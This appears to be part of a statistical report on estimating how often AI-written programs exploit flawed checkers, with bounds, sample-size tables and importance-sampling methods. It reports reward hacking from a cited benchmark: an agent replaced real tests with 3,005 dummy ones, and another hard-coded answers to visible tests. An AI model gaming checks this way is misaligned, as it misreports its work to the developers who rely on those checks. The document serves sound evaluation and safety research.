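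However, the bound assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of counts exactly. The imitating polynomials can have huge coefficients with alternating signs, which magnify small errors in the measured proportions. Tian and colleagues prove a guarantee for their own method in which the part of the error due to a limited number of tasks grows roughly as 3^t for t trials per task. In the earlier example with three exploits in 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, adding more tasks could in principle determine wrong@1,000 almost exactly. The bound does not guarantee this for wrong@10,000, where k equals n².

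A narrow range of possible values at small k does not imply a narrow range at large k. In Liu's voting problem, suppose half of all single answers are correct and the correlation between two answers to the same question is 0.1. Two calls per question then determine the accuracy of a three-vote majority to within 4.5 percentage points. With an unlimited number of votes, the possible accuracies span 90 points.

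Ecologists face a similar problem when they predict how many new species a larger survey will find. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) proved that n samples allow accurate predictions for a survey up to about log n times as large, and that no method can predict accurately beyond that in general. The same problem arises in predicting how many distinct exploits, rather than exploited tasks, a longer search would find.

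### A bound that needs no model

An analyst can put limits on pass@k for any k above n without assuming anything about how success rates vary. Let q be the probability that n attempts at a random task all fail. Then

q^(k/n) ≤ failure rate at k ≤ q

To derive this, let X = (1 − p)^n be the chance that n attempts at a task all fail. The average of X over tasks is q, and the chance that k attempts all fail is X^(k/n). Since X is at most 1 and k/n is at least 1, X^(k/n) is at most X, so its average is at most q, which gives the upper limit. The function x^(k/n) is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average is at least q^(k/n), which gives the lower limit.

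For exploits, q is the probability that n attempts at a random task contain none, so 1 − q is wrong@n. The bound becomes

wrong@n ≤ wrong@k ≤ 1 − (1 − wrong@n)^(k/n)

The lower limit is reached if every checker is either sound or so weak that every attempt exploits it. The upper limit is reached if w is the same on every task. Without further information, both cases remain possible.

In the earlier example, an analyst finds an exploit on 3 of 100 tasks with 100 attempts at each. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for wrong@100 is 0.6% to 8.5%. Putting its lower end into the left side of the bound and its upper end into the right side gives these guaranteed limits:

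| Tasks with an exploit, out of 100 | wrong@1,000 | wrong@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 31% | 0 to 97.5% |
| 3 | 0.6% to 59% | 0.6% to 99.99% |

The three models fitted to this example gave forecasts of 10% to 95% for wrong@10,000. Even that wide range relied on assumptions about how exploits are spread across tasks. If no attempt finds an exploit, the upper limit depends only on k divided by the total number of attempts, here 10,000. As long as k is at least n, the limit is the same however that total is split between tasks and attempts per task.

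The bound is loose because it uses only the tasks with no passes, or no exploits, and ignores how many the other tasks had. In simulated evaluations of Llama 3 8B on MATH with 16 attempts per task, Singh and Singh found that the typical lower and upper limits on the failure rate at k = 1,000 were practically zero and 42%, while the true rate was 6.7%. They outline a sharper interval that would use all the counts but haven't implemented it. It would probably be only slightly sharper for rare exploits, because nearly every task has a count of 0 or 1.

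### What a successful forecast establishes

A forecast can be useful even if the counts don't determine the answer. Analysts can test it by making many more attempts than they used to fit the model, as Kazdan and colleagues did with 10,000 attempts per task. If the forecast matches the results, that is evidence that the assumed distribution is close enough for those tasks. Singh and Singh accept such evidence and recommend reporting how a forecast performed on held-out attempts, alongside the range of values that the counts allow.

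Held-out attempts can support a pass@k forecast only up to the largest k they cover. Kazdan and colleagues note that AI developers need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude above 10,000. On CodeContests, 87 of the 140 tasks had no passes in 10,000 attempts by Llama 3 70B. If all 87 are impossible for the model, pass@1,000,000 is about 38%. If each has a success rate of one in a million, it is about 77%. The observed failures are only 2.4 times as likely in the first case as in the second. A forecast that was perfect up to k = 10,000 could therefore still be far off at a million.

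A forecast may also do well on one measure and badly on another. The GSM8K forecast understated the failure rate about 200-fold, but that error would barely change an average measured in percentage points. More data also doesn't necessarily correct a model with the wrong shape. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that as the number of attempts grows without limit, their forecast converges to a value that may not equal the true pass@k.

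Another option is to make all k attempts at a random subset of the tasks and estimate pass@k or wrong@k directly. This requires no assumption about the distribution, but it adds sampling error because only some tasks are tested. For example, 10,000 attempts allow 1,000 at each of ten tasks. If three of the ten produce an exploit, the 95% interval for wrong@1,000 is 7% to 65%. This is still wide, but the lower limit is about ten times the one from 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks.

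### When the benchmark itself is the target

The theorem concerns tasks drawn at random from a population. Singh and Singh point out that it doesn't apply when an analyst cares only about the tasks in one benchmark and keeps a separate count for each. Each task then has its own unknown success rate, and two different lists of success rates always differ in the probability they give to at least one possible result.

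In the one-attempt example, repeating the evaluation could distinguish the two explanations. If every p is 0 or 1, each task will give the same result again. If every p is 0.5, about half the results will change. But an analyst who has run the evaluation only once can't tell which explanation is right. The best-fitting success rates are p = 1 for every task that passed and p = 0 for every task that failed, even if every task actually has p = 0.5. The polynomial argument still applies to each task, so there is no unbiased estimate of pass@k for k above n. Adding tasks doesn't help, since each one has its own unknown success rate.

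Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, found a related problem even for an ordinary average score. They consider a fixed table of results, such as 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, of which an evaluator carries out only some. Suppose the evaluator runs each task once and 370 runs pass. If all five runs of each task agree, the score for the whole table is exactly 370/880, or about 42%. If two of the five runs pass on every task, the score is 40%, and 370 passes would not be unusual. A confidence interval that is valid for every possible table has to allow for both cases. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with one run per task, any such 95% interval must be at least about one percentage point wide on average for some table of this size, even though all the runs of each task in that table agree and the estimate is therefore exact.

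Running some tasks twice shows whether repeated runs agree. In one design, the evaluator runs all 880 tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time, and the interval is narrower if few of the repeated runs disagree with the first. This design was tested on recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 runs for each of 16 model configurations. In 15 of the 16 cases, the intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs chosen at random from all the recorded results, with a median reduction of 31%. A "run" can also be up to k attempts at a task, stopping at the first pass, so the same design can estimate pass@k for a fixed benchmark.

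## How many attempts are needed to see a rare exploit before deployment?

To have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit with rate w before deployment, a developer needs about 3/w attempts. To be 95% confident that a later search has less than a 10% chance of producing an exploit, the developer needs about 28 clean test attempts for every attempt in that search. An attempt is clean if it isn't an exploit, whether or not the checker accepts it. Both figures assume that all attempts are independent and use the same set-up, and that the developer recognises every exploit in the test.

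### Seeing an exploit with a known rate

On one task, n attempts are all clean with probability (1 − w)^n. If the developer accepts a probability δ of missing the exploit, n must be large enough to make (1 − w)^n at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − w)

For small w, ln(1 − w) is close to −w. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, a 95% chance of seeing the exploit takes about 3/w attempts. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/w.

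| Exploit rate w | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance | wrong@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 69 | 299 | 459 | about 100% |
| 10^-3 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 100% |
| 10^-4 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 63% |
| 10^-5 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 9.5% |
| 10^-6 | 693,147 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 1.0% |

An exploit that occurs at a rate of 10^-5 per attempt is easy to miss in testing but common enough to matter after deployment. A test of 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of missing it. If a hundred users then each run a search of 10,000 attempts on the same task, nine or ten of them will encounter it on average.

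The waiting time also varies a lot. One developer in twenty sees the exploit within about 0.05/w attempts, and one in twenty still hasn't seen it after 3/w attempts, nearly sixty times as many.

### What follows from a clean test

In practice the developer doesn't know w. After n clean attempts, the 95% upper limit on w is the largest rate at which a clean test would still have a probability of at least 5%. Solving (1 − w)^n = δ gives

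upper limit on w = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With δ = 0.05 this is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. It is the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson limit. (The Python function given earlier for that interval reserves 2.5% for each side, so for zero exploits its upper limit on w is about 3.7/n. Setting its level to 0.90 gives the one-sided 95% limit.)

As before, the limit on w converts directly into a limit on wrong@k, the chance of meeting an exploit in k later attempts:

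wrong@k ≤ 1 − δ^(k/n)

The limit depends only on the ratio of test attempts to later attempts.

| Clean test attempts per later attempt | 95% upper limit on the chance of an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 28.4 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 298 | 1% |

A test that has as many attempts as the later search and finds no exploits is almost worthless by this standard, because it only shows that the risk is below 95%. To lower that limit to r, the ratio of test attempts to later attempts, n/k, must be ln δ / ln(1 − r), which is 28.4 for δ = 0.05 and r = 0.1. A search of 10,000 attempts would then need about 284,000 test attempts without an exploit. A laboratory that can run only 10,000 test attempts can establish the 10% limit for about 350 later attempts.

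```python
from math import ceil, log, log1p

def attempts_to_see(w, miss=0.05):
    """Attempts for a 1 - miss chance of at least one exploit."""
    return ceil(log(miss) / log1p(-w))

def clean_attempts_needed(k, risk, miss=0.05):
    """Clean attempts that limit the risk in k later attempts."""
    return ceil(k * log(miss) / log1p(-risk))
```

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use the same one-sided limit to decide whether to accept a control policy from an outside supplier. They run the policy in a simulator and count an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or breaks a safety limit. They accept the policy only if the upper limit on its failure rate is below a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 5% and 90% confidence, this takes 45 episodes with no failures, or 77 with one failure. They reset the simulator to a new random state before each episode because the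 upper limit is valid only if the episodes are independent.

### The chance that the next attempts are also clean

A Bayesian analyst can calculate a single probability that the next k attempts will be clean, by averaging (1 − w)^k over the values of w that remain plausible. If every w between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the test, n clean attempts turn the uniform prior into Beta(1, n + 1), and the average is

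P(next k attempts are clean) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

With the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), it is approximately √[n/(n + k)].

| Later attempts k | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| n/10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| n | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10n | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 100n | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Keeping the average risk below 10% takes about nine clean attempts per later attempt with the uniform prior and 4.3 with the Jeffreys prior, compared with 28 before. However, the average risk can be 10% while a substantial chance remains that the true risk is much higher. Being 95% sure that the true risk is below 10% again takes 28 clean attempts per later attempt with the uniform prior, and about 18 with the Jeffreys prior. With the uniform prior, the entire drop from 28 to nine therefore comes from limiting the average risk instead of requiring 95% confidence.

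Both priors give no weight to the possibility that the checker is sound, with w exactly 0. Allowing for it can change the answer completely. Suppose a test of 1,000 attempts was clean and the later search will have 10,000:

| Belief before the test | Chance of an exploit in the later search |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 91% |
| Jeffreys prior | 70% |
| Half of checkers are sound; for the rest, w is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^-8 to 1 | 8% |
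| Half of checkers are sound; for the rest, w is uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.1% |

The last two rows make different assumptions about how common very rare exploits are. Under a uniform distribution, 99% of faulty checkers have w above 0.01 and would almost certainly have failed a test of 1,000 attempts, so a checker that passed is probably sound. Under a distribution that is uniform on a logarithmic scale, 59% of faulty checkers would pass the same test. A clean test can't show which assumption is right, so the analyst needs other evidence about how often checkers are sound and how rare exploits are in faulty ones.

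### The same limit in software reliability

Safety-critical software poses a similar problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, for the chance that a program fails on at least one of n inputs. If a flight-control program is allowed a failure probability of 10^-9 per ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure must be about 10^10 hours. Seeing one failure would take, on average, 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

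Testing is feasible when tests run much faster than inputs arrive in real use. Butler and Finelli assume that each test takes a tenth of a second. With the same reliability requirement, a system that receives ten inputs per second would need over a million years of testing, but one that receives one input a month would need only 16 days. Searches for programs rarely have this advantage, because an attempt during testing usually takes as long as one after deployment. Someone also has to judge whether the accepted program is wrong.

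Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the Bayesian result in continuous time. With a flat prior on the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. An observer with no other evidence would therefore have to see 10^9 hours of failure-free operation before the median time to the next failure reached 10^9 hours.

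They then asked how strong the other evidence would have to be. Suppose a system must have a median time to failure of a million hours, but the test lasts only a thousand. In one of their examples, the observer can accept the system after a clean test only if the observer already gave it a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, because the test raises that chance only to 50%.

Littlewood and Strigini considered where such a strong belief might come from and found each source too weak on its own:

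- A good development method may have worked before. But if it succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%.
- A proof may contain an error. Even a correct proof concerns a formal description, which may not match what people need, as the empty-list program shows.
- Several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than one, but they didn't expect the improvement to be dramatic.

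They also mention a British nuclear guideline that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that rate with 95% confidence.

Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their main conclusion but changed the emphasis. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and how correct behaviour was judged had become more important. Littlewood and Strigini denied having proposed a universal numerical limit, since what can be shown depends on the system and the evidence available. They also pointed out that good development practices are mainly evidence that a program has no dangerous faults, rather than that it has a particular low failure rate.

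Evidence that w is exactly 0 can come from inspecting checkers instead of making more attempts. Xie and colleagues found about 6% of VeriContest's specifications incomplete, so a developer with similar specifications might start with at most 94% confidence that any one of them is complete. At 94%, if the incomplete ones have exploit rates spread over the logarithmic scale above, the chance of an exploit in 10,000 more attempts after 1,000 clean ones is 0.8%. That is far below what the clean test alone could justify, but it depends on the 94% and on the assumed spread of rates.

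Combining two checkers doesn't solve the problem. If each accepts 1% of wrong programs and their mistakes are independent, only 0.01% of wrong programs will pass both. But Butler and Finelli warn against assuming independence, because a test of reasonable length can't confirm it. In their example, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Someone who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of several hundred. In an experiment they describe, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would imply.

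### A clean record on twenty long tasks

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found no successful exploits in 1,300 runs. The benchmark has 20 software projects, such as rewriting Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in the language Rust. An agent has between two and ten hours for each project. The paper tested 13 combinations of agent and model, running each five times on every project. A language model then read the record of each run and looked for deliberate attempts to get around the checker. It found attempts in 132 submissions, and the checker rejected all of them.

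In one of these runs, an agent decided the Kubernetes task was infeasible. The checker required at least 3,000 passing tests, so the agent wrote a build script that emptied the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones. Checks on the tests and build tools caught all ten bypasses on this task.

Two upper limits follow from the clean record, and they apply to different rates:

- With no successful exploit in 1,300 runs, the 95% limit on the exploit rate per run is 0.23%.
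- With no success among 132 bypasses, the 95% limit on the checker's miss rate is 2.2%.

The first limit is lower mainly because most runs contained no bypass and so did not test the checker. It is therefore a poor guide to agents that attempt bypasses more often. A bypass appeared in 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's runs and 26% of GPT-5.5's. If every run contained one, the exploit rate could be as high as the miss rate, 2.2%. Even for the same mix of agents and tasks, 1,300 clean runs show that the risk of an exploit is below 10% only for the next 45 runs.

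Both limits also depend on the language model that read the records. A successful exploit that left no trace in them would look like a legitimate success, and Desai and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. No combination of agent and model passed more than 30% of its runs, so at most 390 runs could contain such an exploit, few enough for people to review by hand.

Clustering weakens the evidence further. The 0.23% limit is valid for the average over these 20 tasks and 13 combinations even if their exploit rates differ, because for a given average, a clean record is most likely when all the rates are equal. But the limits for individual tasks are higher. With 65 clean runs, the limit for a single task is 4.5%, and with only five clean runs for one agent and model on that task, it is 45%.

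For new tasks, the number of tasks matters more than the number of runs. If a few checkers are so weak that every run exploits them and the others are sound, 65 runs on a task give no more information than one run. The sample size is then 20 tasks, and the upper limit on the exploit rate is 14%. The 132 bypasses came from only ten tasks, so by the same reasoning the upper limit on the miss rate is 26%.

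The bypasses were also similar. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 96 of them, but Desai and colleagues list only seven recurring methods. A checker that can detect one method will probably reject it every time, so a hundred repetitions add little evidence about untried methods. If the seven were a random sample of all the methods agents might use, the upper limit on the share of methods that would succeed would be 35%.

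### Exploits that exist on only a few tasks

When exploits exist on only a few tasks, a test should cover many tasks instead of making many attempts at each. Suppose 1% of tasks have a weak checker, which one attempt in a hundred exploits, and all other checkers are sound. The average exploit rate is then 10^-4. A developer with 30,000 attempts can divide them in several ways:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Chance of seeing an exploit |
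|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 85% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 26% |

A sample of 30 tasks probably contains no weak checker, in which case no number of attempts will reveal an exploit. A benchmark the size of HumanEval (164 tasks) would have a 19% chance of containing none. But new tasks cost money to write, and ten attempts at each of 3,000 tasks are nearly as good as one attempt at each of 30,000.

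The ratio of 28 test attempts per later attempt also applies to random tasks, whether or not they share the same w. Suppose a developer makes n attempts at each of M random tasks and finds no exploit. For a later search of k attempts at one new task, with k at least n, the bound that needs no model then gives, with 95% confidence,

wrong@k ≤ 1 − 0.05^(k/(Mn))

where Mn is the total number of test attempts. If n equals k, a limit just below 10% takes 29 full test searches, each on a different task.

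Making more than k attempts per task doesn't improve this guarantee. If weak checkers always fail and the others never do, the extra attempts add no information, and the limit stays at 1 − 0.05^(1/M). But if a developer cares about one particular task or a fixed set of tasks, attempts at other tasks can't replace attempts at those.

### A judge that misses some exploits

If the judge detects only a fraction d of exploits, the developer sees them at a rate of wd instead of w. The developer then needs about 3/(wd) attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one, and n attempts with no detected exploit give an upper limit on w of about 3/(nd). If the judge misses half of all exploits, both figures double.

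The developer can estimate d by giving the judge programs already known to be exploits. Suppose it recognises 6 out of 10. The lower limit on d is 0.26, and after 30,000 attempts in which the judge found nothing, the upper limit on w is 0.00047, compared with 0.0001 for a perfect judge. If it recognises all of 50 known exploits, the limit is 0.00013. (Each of the two limits here has 97.5% confidence, so that both hold together with at least 95%.)

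This correction assumes that unknown exploits are as easy to recognise as the known ones. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) discusses the same problem in fuzzing, which feeds a program many automatically generated inputs to look for security holes. A tool that detects memory errors will flag a buffer overflow, but an input that gives an attacker extra access rights can go undetected even when the fuzzer generates it. If d is zero for some kind of exploit, clean attempts can't put an upper limit on its rate, however many are run.

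### New kinds of exploit after a repair

A developer who finds an exploit usually repairs the checker. Running the repaired checker on the saved programs will then show no passing exploits, but the rule of three doesn't apply to this result because the developer designed the repair to reject the exploits among those programs.

Suppose a checker has 100 gaps, and each attempt has a probability of 10^-4 of exploiting any particular one, so that w is 0.01. In 1,000 attempts the developer will find between nine and ten of the gaps on average. Repairing them lowers w only to about 0.009, because some 90 gaps remain. But none of the saved programs can exploit the repaired checker, so applying the rule of three to them would wrongly put w below 0.003.

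The Good–Turing estimator, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, avoids this mistake. It estimates the probability that the next attempt shows a kind of exploit that nobody has seen yet:

estimated chance of a new kind = f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. Let pᵢ be the probability of kind i. The expected number of kinds seen once is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1). Dividing by n leaves Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1), which is the probability that an attempt shows a kind absent from n − 1 others. The estimator is therefore very slightly too high for the attempt after the n-th. In the example, about nine kinds will have appeared once, so the estimate is 9/1,000, the rate that remains after the repairs.

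In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought this estimator from ecology to software testing, treating program behaviours as species. He also adapted formulas for predicting how many new kinds further testing will find. These formulas first estimate the number of unseen kinds as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and twice. If 1,000 attempts show eight kinds once and two kinds twice, the estimate is 16 unseen kinds. Another 1,000 attempts should reveal about six of them and reduce the chance of finding a new kind per attempt from 0.8% to about 0.5%. The estimate of unseen kinds is likely to be too low if many kinds are extremely rare.

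If nobody has found an exploit, f₁ is zero and so is the Good–Turing estimate, which is no more useful than the zero estimate of wrong@k. Böhme suggests counting all kinds of behaviour, such as the paths inputs take through a program. An exploit nobody has seen is one of the unseen behaviours, so its probability can't exceed their total. But f₁/n has no stated confidence level, and it is larger than the rule-of-three limit if more than three behaviours have appeared only once. Where the judge is reliable, the rule of three is better after a test that finds no exploits, and Good–Turing is more useful once some have turned up.

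Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because testing tends to find the most common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also fail or introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini want a long period without failures after the last repair.

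Rerunning the test after every repair can produce a clean result by luck. Suppose w is 3/n and the repairs have no effect. Each test of n attempts then has a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance that at least one of ten tests is clean is 40%. A developer who reports the last test should also report how many came before it.

### When the bounds no longer hold

A clean test limits the risk only for attempts like those in the test. If the mix of tasks changes but no task becomes more than ten times as common, the upper limit on the average w rises at most tenfold. The test gives no limit for kinds of task it left out. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which estimates how the risk of unwanted behaviour grows with the number of queries, has the same limitation because it assumes that the test queries represent later ones. It proposes drawing test queries from past usage or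 a small trial release, and updating the forecasts during deployment.

Changing the model or the software around it has a similar effect. Desai and colleagues classified the failed runs on ten of their tasks and found that, with GPT-5.5, attempts to cheat accounted for 24% of failures in OpenAI's own agent, Codex, and 57% in an open-source agent called Terminus. Seeing no cheating in one agent is therefore weak evidence that the same model won't cheat in the other.

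The bounds can fail completely for searches that learn from feedback. Suppose an exploit requires three separate changes to a program, and each attempt has a 1% chance of making each one. Independent attempts must make all three at once, so w is 10^-6, and a 95% chance of seeing the exploit takes three million attempts. Now suppose the checker reports how many tests passed, and each change, made in the right order, makes one more test pass. A search that keeps every improvement needs about 100 attempts per change on average, or 300 in all, and finds the exploit within about 630 attempts 95% of the time. GenProg searches in a similar way. A test of 30,000 independent attempts would miss the exploit 97% of the time.

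Attempts can remain independent even if the agent receives feedback during each one, provided the next attempt starts afresh. In one run on a task about WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers, an agent worked for about 1,500 steps before it wrote code that recognised the visible tests and returned the expected answers, but the whole run still counts as one attempt. Attempts are no longer independent when a later one can read information from earlier ones, for example in shared memory, shared files or the checker's previous messages.

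Shared information also makes the test less informative. If groups of ten attempts work from the same notes, 1,000 clean attempts may provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, in which case the upper limit on w rises from 0.3% to 3%. In the later search, one attempt that discovers a gap can pass it on to all the others, so one exploit may lead to hundreds more.

Some evidence suggests that statistical estimates can stay accurate when a search adapts to feedback. Böhme tested the ecological estimators on AFL, a fuzzer that chooses new inputs based on the results of earlier ones. Over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimators were reasonably accurate, and their errors shrank as the number of inputs grew. But the estimates came from the same adaptive search they were used to predict, so the results don't support using independent attempts to predict an adaptive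 search.

The developer can restore the bound by testing the adaptive search as a whole. Each test starts from scratch on a new random task, with the same feedback and limit of k attempts as the later search. If 29 such searches find no exploit, the chance that the next one will find one is below 10% with 95% confidence, regardless of how the attempts within a search depend on one another. This takes about as many attempts as before, but the developer can no longer replace the full searches with a larger number of shorter ones.

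## Can a rare exploit rate be measured with fewer attempts?

An analyst can measure a rare exploit rate with far fewer attempts by making the exploit common and then correcting the estimate for that change. In one set of tests on language models, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and another method saved much more on rarer events. But these methods only reduce the attempts needed to measure exploits that the analyst can provoke. Ruling out unknown kinds still takes as many attempts as before. The main tests also concern harmful or mistaken text, not programs that get past a checker.

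A more efficient method could save many attempts, because measuring an exploit rate takes far more of them than seeing one exploit. With ordinary sampling, estimating the rate w with a standard error of 10% of w takes about 100/w attempts, or a million for w = 10^-4.

### Sampling where exploits are common

The correction is called importance sampling:

1. Make n attempts with an altered generator that produces exploits often.
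2. Give each exploit x among them the weight P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability that the original generator writes exactly x, and Q(x) is the same probability for the altered one.
3. Add up the weights and divide by n.

A language model writes one token at a time, so P(x) is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens of x. To see that the estimate is unbiased, let h(x) be 1 if x is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The average contribution of one attempt is

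Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x) = Σ P(x) h(x) = w

This requires Q(x) to be above zero for every exploit that the original generator can write.

Suppose the checker for the sorting task accepts two wrong programs, one that returns an empty list and one that always returns a list containing only 7. The original generator writes the first with probability 10^-5 and the second with probability 9 × 10^-5, so w = 10^-4. An altered generator makes each of them 2,500 times as likely. In 200 attempts it produces about 50 exploits, each with a weight of 1/2,500, or 0.0004. The estimate is 50 × 0.0004/200 = 0.0001, with a standard error of 12% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need about 670,000 attempts to be as precise.

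The result also gives wrong@k on that task for any k. Here the 95% interval for wrong@10,000 is about 53% to 71%. Unlike a beta-binomial forecast, this estimate requires no assumption about how exploit rates vary between tasks.

```python
import numpy as np

def exploit_rate(log_p, log_q, exploit):
    """Estimate w, with its standard error, from altered attempts."""
    weights = np.exp(np.asarray(log_p) - np.asarray(log_q))
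    terms = weights * np.asarray(exploit)
    return terms.mean(), terms.std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(len(terms))
```

### A confident estimate that is too low

The example worked because the altered generator made both exploits more common by the same factor. The next table shows what happens with 200 attempts when the factors differ.

| Altered generator's probability of the empty list | Of the list containing 7 | Estimate of w (true value 10^-4) |
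|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.225 | about 10^-4 |
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | about 10^-5 in 98% of samples, about 0.0045 in the rest |
| 0.25 | 0 | about 10^-5 in every sample |

In the second row, the program that returns 7 has a weight of 0.9. It turns up in only 2% of samples, and when it does, the estimate is 45 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, because these rare overestimates balance the common underestimates. But an analyst who takes one sample will almost certainly see about 50 copies of the empty-list program, all with the same tiny weight, and report a rate of 10^-5 with a standard error of 12%, when the true rate is ten times higher. In the third row, the estimator is biased.

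Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. If r is the altered generator's exploit rate,

variance of the estimate / w² = (1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D measures how much the altered generator changes the relative frequencies of different exploits. It is the sum over all exploits of (share under the original generator)² / (share under the altered generator), minus 1, where an exploit's share is its fraction of all exploits from that generator. D is 0 in the first row. In the second row it is about 2,000, which makes the true standard error about 640% of w, not 12%.

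An analyst can't calculate D reliably from the sample, because the exploits that contribute most to it are missing. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that observed weights can't show that the altered generator covers every exploit. In the last two rows, the observed exploit weights are typically all equal, so the usual warning sign, a wide spread of weights, doesn't appear. Another check is whether the weights of all attempts, exploits or not, average 1. Missing an exploit with probability 9 × 10^-5 lowers that average by 0.00009, which is far too little to notice.

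Drawing half the attempts from the original generator prevents the worst failures of importance sampling. If the analyst weights every attempt by P/(P/2 + Q/2), no weight exceeds 2, the variance is at most about twice that of ordinary sampling, and every exploit the original generator can write has some chance of appearing. But if the original generator produces an exploit at a rate of 9 × 10^-5 and the altered generator never produces it, the analyst still needs about 33,000 attempts from the original generator for a 95% chance of seeing it, the same number as without importance sampling.

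### Tests on harmful and mistaken text

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often five safety-trained models respond harmfully to 313 harmful requests. Such responses are often rare but still possible. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of requests produced at least one.

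For each model, they prepared an altered version that was more likely to respond harmfully, sampled from it, and reweighted the results. A second language model judged which responses were harmful. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates on the order of 10^-4. An event that rare would not appear at all in 95% of ordinary sets of 500 samples. They also measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts in response to harmless questions. The advantage over ordinary sampling was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

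The evidence is weaker for the rarest responses. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, in which a response with a rate of 10^-4 appears once on average. The comparison plots leave out requests whose reference value was zero. A request with a true rate of 10^-4 has a 37% chance of being left out for this reason, and the reference values that remain are 58% too high on average. Some of the estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12, which is far too low to check with 10,000 samples.

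Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the rate by several orders of magnitude. If the same is true of programming tasks, an exploit rate measured for one description of a task is a poor predictor of the rate for another description of the same task.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with probabilities as low as 10^-9, using two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Measuring a rate of 10^-9 with a standard error of 10% would take about 10^11 ordinary samples, so they chose events whose true probability they could find another way. Most were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the output. The model gives a probability for that token at each step, so every sample provides information about its rate even if the token never appears.

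For token events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to prepare the altered model. With GPT-2 and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 10^-8 from 10^-5, but not from 10^-7.

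### Extrapolating from the riskiest tasks

Importance sampling measures the rate on one task or request at a time. An analyst may also want to know how high the rate will be on the worst of many untested tasks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* addresses this with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

The method starts with each query's probability p of producing an unwanted output, and converts it into a score:

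score = −ln(−ln p)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly with the score in the upper tail. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, it finds the score at which the line predicts a share of 1 in 100,000 and converts that score back into a probability.

The steps are the same with tasks in place of queries and w in place of p. Suppose the top 1% of tasks have an exploit rate of at least 10^-4 and the top 0.1% have a rate of at least 10^-3. A line through these two points gives:

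| Top share of tasks | Exploit rate w | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.0056 | −1.64 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.021 | −1.36 |

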